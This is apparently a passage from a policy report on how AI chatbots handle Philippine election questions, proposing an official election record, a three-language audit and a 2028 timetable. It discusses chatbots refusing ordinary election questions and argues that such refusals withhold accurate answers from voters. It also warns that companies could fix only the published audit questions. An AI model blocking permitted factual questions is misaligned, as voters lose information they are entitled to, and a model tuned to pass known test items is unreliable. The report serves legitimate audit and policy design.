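Blocking election questions also withholds good answers from voters. AlgorithmWatch found clear factual errors in only about 5% to 10% of the answers Copilot gave, and 93% of those answers included links. If Copilot would have answered the blocked questions equally well, blocking 100 of them would have prevented 5 to 10 clearly wrong answers and withheld at least 90 others. That may be worthwhile if voters then go to the election commission, but not if they go to a Facebook page with a false polling date.

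Many voters would notice the loss. Lepper (2026) reports that one in five voters in a British poll by the think tank Demos had used an AI service to find information about the 2026 local and devolved elections. Official sources may not help these voters either. In Sri Lanka, for example, the commission's website had no current list of candidates.

AI companies are moving away from general refusals. Bernard (2026) notes in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model when they measure bias. Google's Gemini now answers election questions.

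A sensible policy for a chatbot would depend on the question. The chatbot can give the polling date in one sentence, with a link to the official notice. It should list the candidates for mayor only if it can find the complete official list, and it should decline to tell anyone whom to vote for.

Interaksyon's *Pinoy urges fellow voters to check registration records after discovering 'deactivated' status* (2026) describes a Filipino who found that Comelec had deactivated his registration. A chatbot can't look up a voter's record, so the most useful answer to a question about registration status would explain how to check it and which office can restore it. This would help much more than a refusal or a guess.

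### The companies' election policies in 2026

The companies that published detailed election measures in 2026 concentrated on the United States, with some extra help for Brazil. None of the measures in the table is specific to the Philippines.

| Company | Election information in its chatbot | What this offers a Filipino voter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Official voting information for the US; live results for the US and Brazil | Web search with links |
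| Google | Official voting information and live results for the US | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic | A banner linking to official US voting information; a similar one planned for Brazil | Web search, and a plan to look at other countries |
| Meta | No published election safeguards for its chatbot as of June | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's American service works "across languages", so a Tagalog speaker in California may get more reliable voting information in Tagalog than one in Manila. The difference comes from Democracy Works, which compiles the information with state and local officials and tracks changes. Google also uses Democracy Works (Richardson, 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). Without a similar supplier in the Philippines, a company willing to offer the same service there would have no comparable source to connect to.

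Web search is a weaker substitute because searching alone doesn't guarantee a good answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95% of questions about the American midterms, but the same model often gave incomplete or wrong answers in the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, which used different questions.

Meta is the most important omission for the Philippines because it builds its chatbot into Facebook and Messenger. Microsoft had not updated its election commitments by June either, and xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear election policy, according to Bernard.

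### An election record for chatbots

Fact-checks, like news articles, can go out of date. VERA Files' *House has NOT approved moving SK, barangay elex to 2028* (10 August 2026) correctly stated that the barangay election was still due on 2 November. The page became misleading once a law postponed the election.

A maintained election record would put the current answer, its legal basis and its history on one page. For the barangay election, it might have looked like this in late October 2026:

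| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of vote | 13 November 2028 |
| Legal basis | Republic Act 12326 |
| Dates no longer valid | 1 December 2025; 2 November 2026 |
| False date in circulation | 14 December 2026 |
| Filing of candidacies | Comelec has not announced the dates |
| Court cases | Petitions before the Supreme Court; no order against the law |
| Last checked | 25 October 2026 |

Including the old and false dates would let a search for either lead to the correction. A chatbot or a careful voter could use the last line to judge how far to trust the rest.

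Comelec already publishes corrections, but not always where chatbots can find them. For Comelec's October denial of the false December date, VERA Files links to a Facebook post, which many web crawlers can't read. In the American audit, only Meta's chatbot often cited social media. Comelec should also post its corrections on an ordinary web page, as text rather than images, in English, Filipino, Cebuano and the other major regional languages.

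If the record's Cebuano version gave the wrong deadline, every chatbot that used it might repeat the error. Native speakers would therefore have to check each version, and the page should show every change and its date. An independent election watchdog such as Namfrel could keep a public copy, so that nobody could alter a date unnoticed. The record wouldn't help a chatbot that didn't search, so somebody also has to test the answers chatbots give.

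### A pre-election audit in three languages

The American audit by de la Fuente and colleagues is a good model for the Philippines, though an audit there would need several changes. They asked current and former election officials whether the questions sounded like those of real voters. They wrote full answers from official sources before grading anything, and re-examined the cases where English and Spanish results differed most.

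Local people should write the questions in each language instead of translating an American list. A question about deactivated registration might be "Deactivated daw ang registration ko, ano'ng gagawin ko?" in Taglish and "Deactivated kuno ang akong registration, unsay akong buhaton?" in Cebuano. Both mean "They say my registration is deactivated, what should I do?" Native speakers should grade the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

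The auditors should use the free apps that most voters use, from a connection in the Philippines. Developer interfaces are easier to automate but can produce very different results. In the German study, 45% to 60% of the answers from Gemini's developer interface were inaccurate, while the public app blocked nearly all election questions.

The next decision is how many questions to ask. Suppose a chatbot's true accuracy is 70% in English and 60% in Filipino. Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists, and only a 5% chance of reporting a gap if there is none. The number of independent answers they need in each language is:

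[1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 356

The 0.65 is the average of the two accuracy rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a 20-point gap, between 70% and 50%, would take only 93 answers per language, while detecting a five-point gap, between 70% and 65%, would take 1,377.

If auditors reach 360 answers by asking 72 questions five times each, many of the errors they find may be repeats. A chatbot that keeps finding the old fact-check about the barangay election will give the wrong date all five times, and the auditors will have learned about only one failure. AlgorithmWatch likewise found that errors often recurred.

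Statisticians express this as a correlation between runs of the same question, where 0 means that the runs are independent and 1 means that they always agree. With an assumed correlation of 0.7, the 360 answers would be worth:

360 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.7) ≈ 95 independent answers

Asking several chatbots the same question doesn't solve the problem either, because they can share sources and mistakes, as the Tamil answers in Sri Lanka suggested. The audit therefore needs about 360 different questions for each chatbot, covering a range of rules and places.

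Asking the same questions in each language can reduce the number of questions needed, because auditors can compare the answers in pairs. If 15% of questions get a correct answer only in English and 5% only in Filipino, about 155 questions would be enough to detect the ten-point gap. Auditors won't know those percentages in advance, so 360 is a safer target.

Repeated runs are still worth doing because they also measure how consistently a chatbot answers the same question. If a chatbot gives the right polling date in three runs out of five, many voters will get the wrong one even if the auditors' first answer was correct. The following budget covers 9,000 answers: auditors ask each of five chatbots 360 questions in each of three languages, then ask 60 of those questions four more times.

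| Task | Time allowed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write 360 questions and model answers | 20 minutes each | 120 |
| Write versions in the other two languages | 10 minutes for each of 720 | 120 |
| Collect 9,000 answers | 1 minute each | 150 |
| Grade them | 3 minutes each | 450 |
| Have a second person grade one in five | 3 minutes each | 90 |

The total is 930 hours, or about 116 working days. At an assumed 1,500 pesos a day, the labour would cost around 174,000 pesos (about €3,100), less than 5% of the reported cost of the pro-Beijing network exposed by Rappler. The times are guesses, and a question about a disputed rule could take much longer than 20 minutes to research, but the audit would be affordable even at three times the price.

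Monitoring results have to come out before the vote, early enough for companies to react. AfricTivistes' *Bots Do Lie* (2025), a report on chatbots and Senegal's parliamentary election, appeared nine months after polling day. AlgorithmWatch reported its findings on two German elections to the companies, then checked for changes around a third election three weeks later. Microsoft had improved its safeguards, and Copilot's overall blocking rate had risen from about 35% to 80%. The other companies had made no visible change.

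The auditors should keep about a third of their questions secret until the final round. Otherwise, a company could correct its model's answers to the published questions one by one and leave similar errors in place.

### A timetable for 2028

The next national and local elections are due on 8 May 2028, the second Monday of the month. The schedule below assumes that candidates will file their papers in October 2027, as candidates for the 2025 midterms did in October 2024.

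| When | Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2027 | Publish the election record and agree on who checks each language | Comelec, with Namfrel keeping a copy |
| By June 2027 | Adopt a code on political clients and influencers | Ad Standards Council and PR associations |
| October to December 2027 | Add the official candidate lists, including local races | Comelec |
| October to December 2027 | Write the audit questions and model answers | Universities in Manila and Cebu, with local journalists |
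| January 2028 | Run the first audit and send the errors to the companies | The same universities |
| February 2028 | Publish advance explanations of likely rumours | Tsek.ph |
| February to March 2028 | Correct the errors and connect chatbots to the record | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and others |
| Early April 2028 | Repeat the audit, including the secret questions, and publish all results | The universities |
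| Last two weeks before the vote | Ask 20 essential questions every day in each language | Tsek.ph members |
| Last two weeks before the vote | Remove false polling dates and fake networks, and log each decision | Meta, TikTok and other platforms |
| 8 May 2028 | Post any change to polling places on the record first, then on Facebook | Comelec |
| June to August 2028 | Compare spending reports and audit 200 candidates drawn by lot | Comelec, with journalists observing the draw |
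| By September 2028 | Release data on removed accounts to approved researchers | The platforms |
| By October 2028 | Update the record and repeat the daily questions for the barangay election on 13 November | Comelec and Tsek.ph |

If money or time runs short, the election record and the 20 daily questions should come first. They need no new law, and a small team could check the answers each morning. The spending rules would take longest because Congress would have to change the limits. Supporters of those rules would do better to start in 2027 than to wait until the campaign, when many legislators will be hiring.
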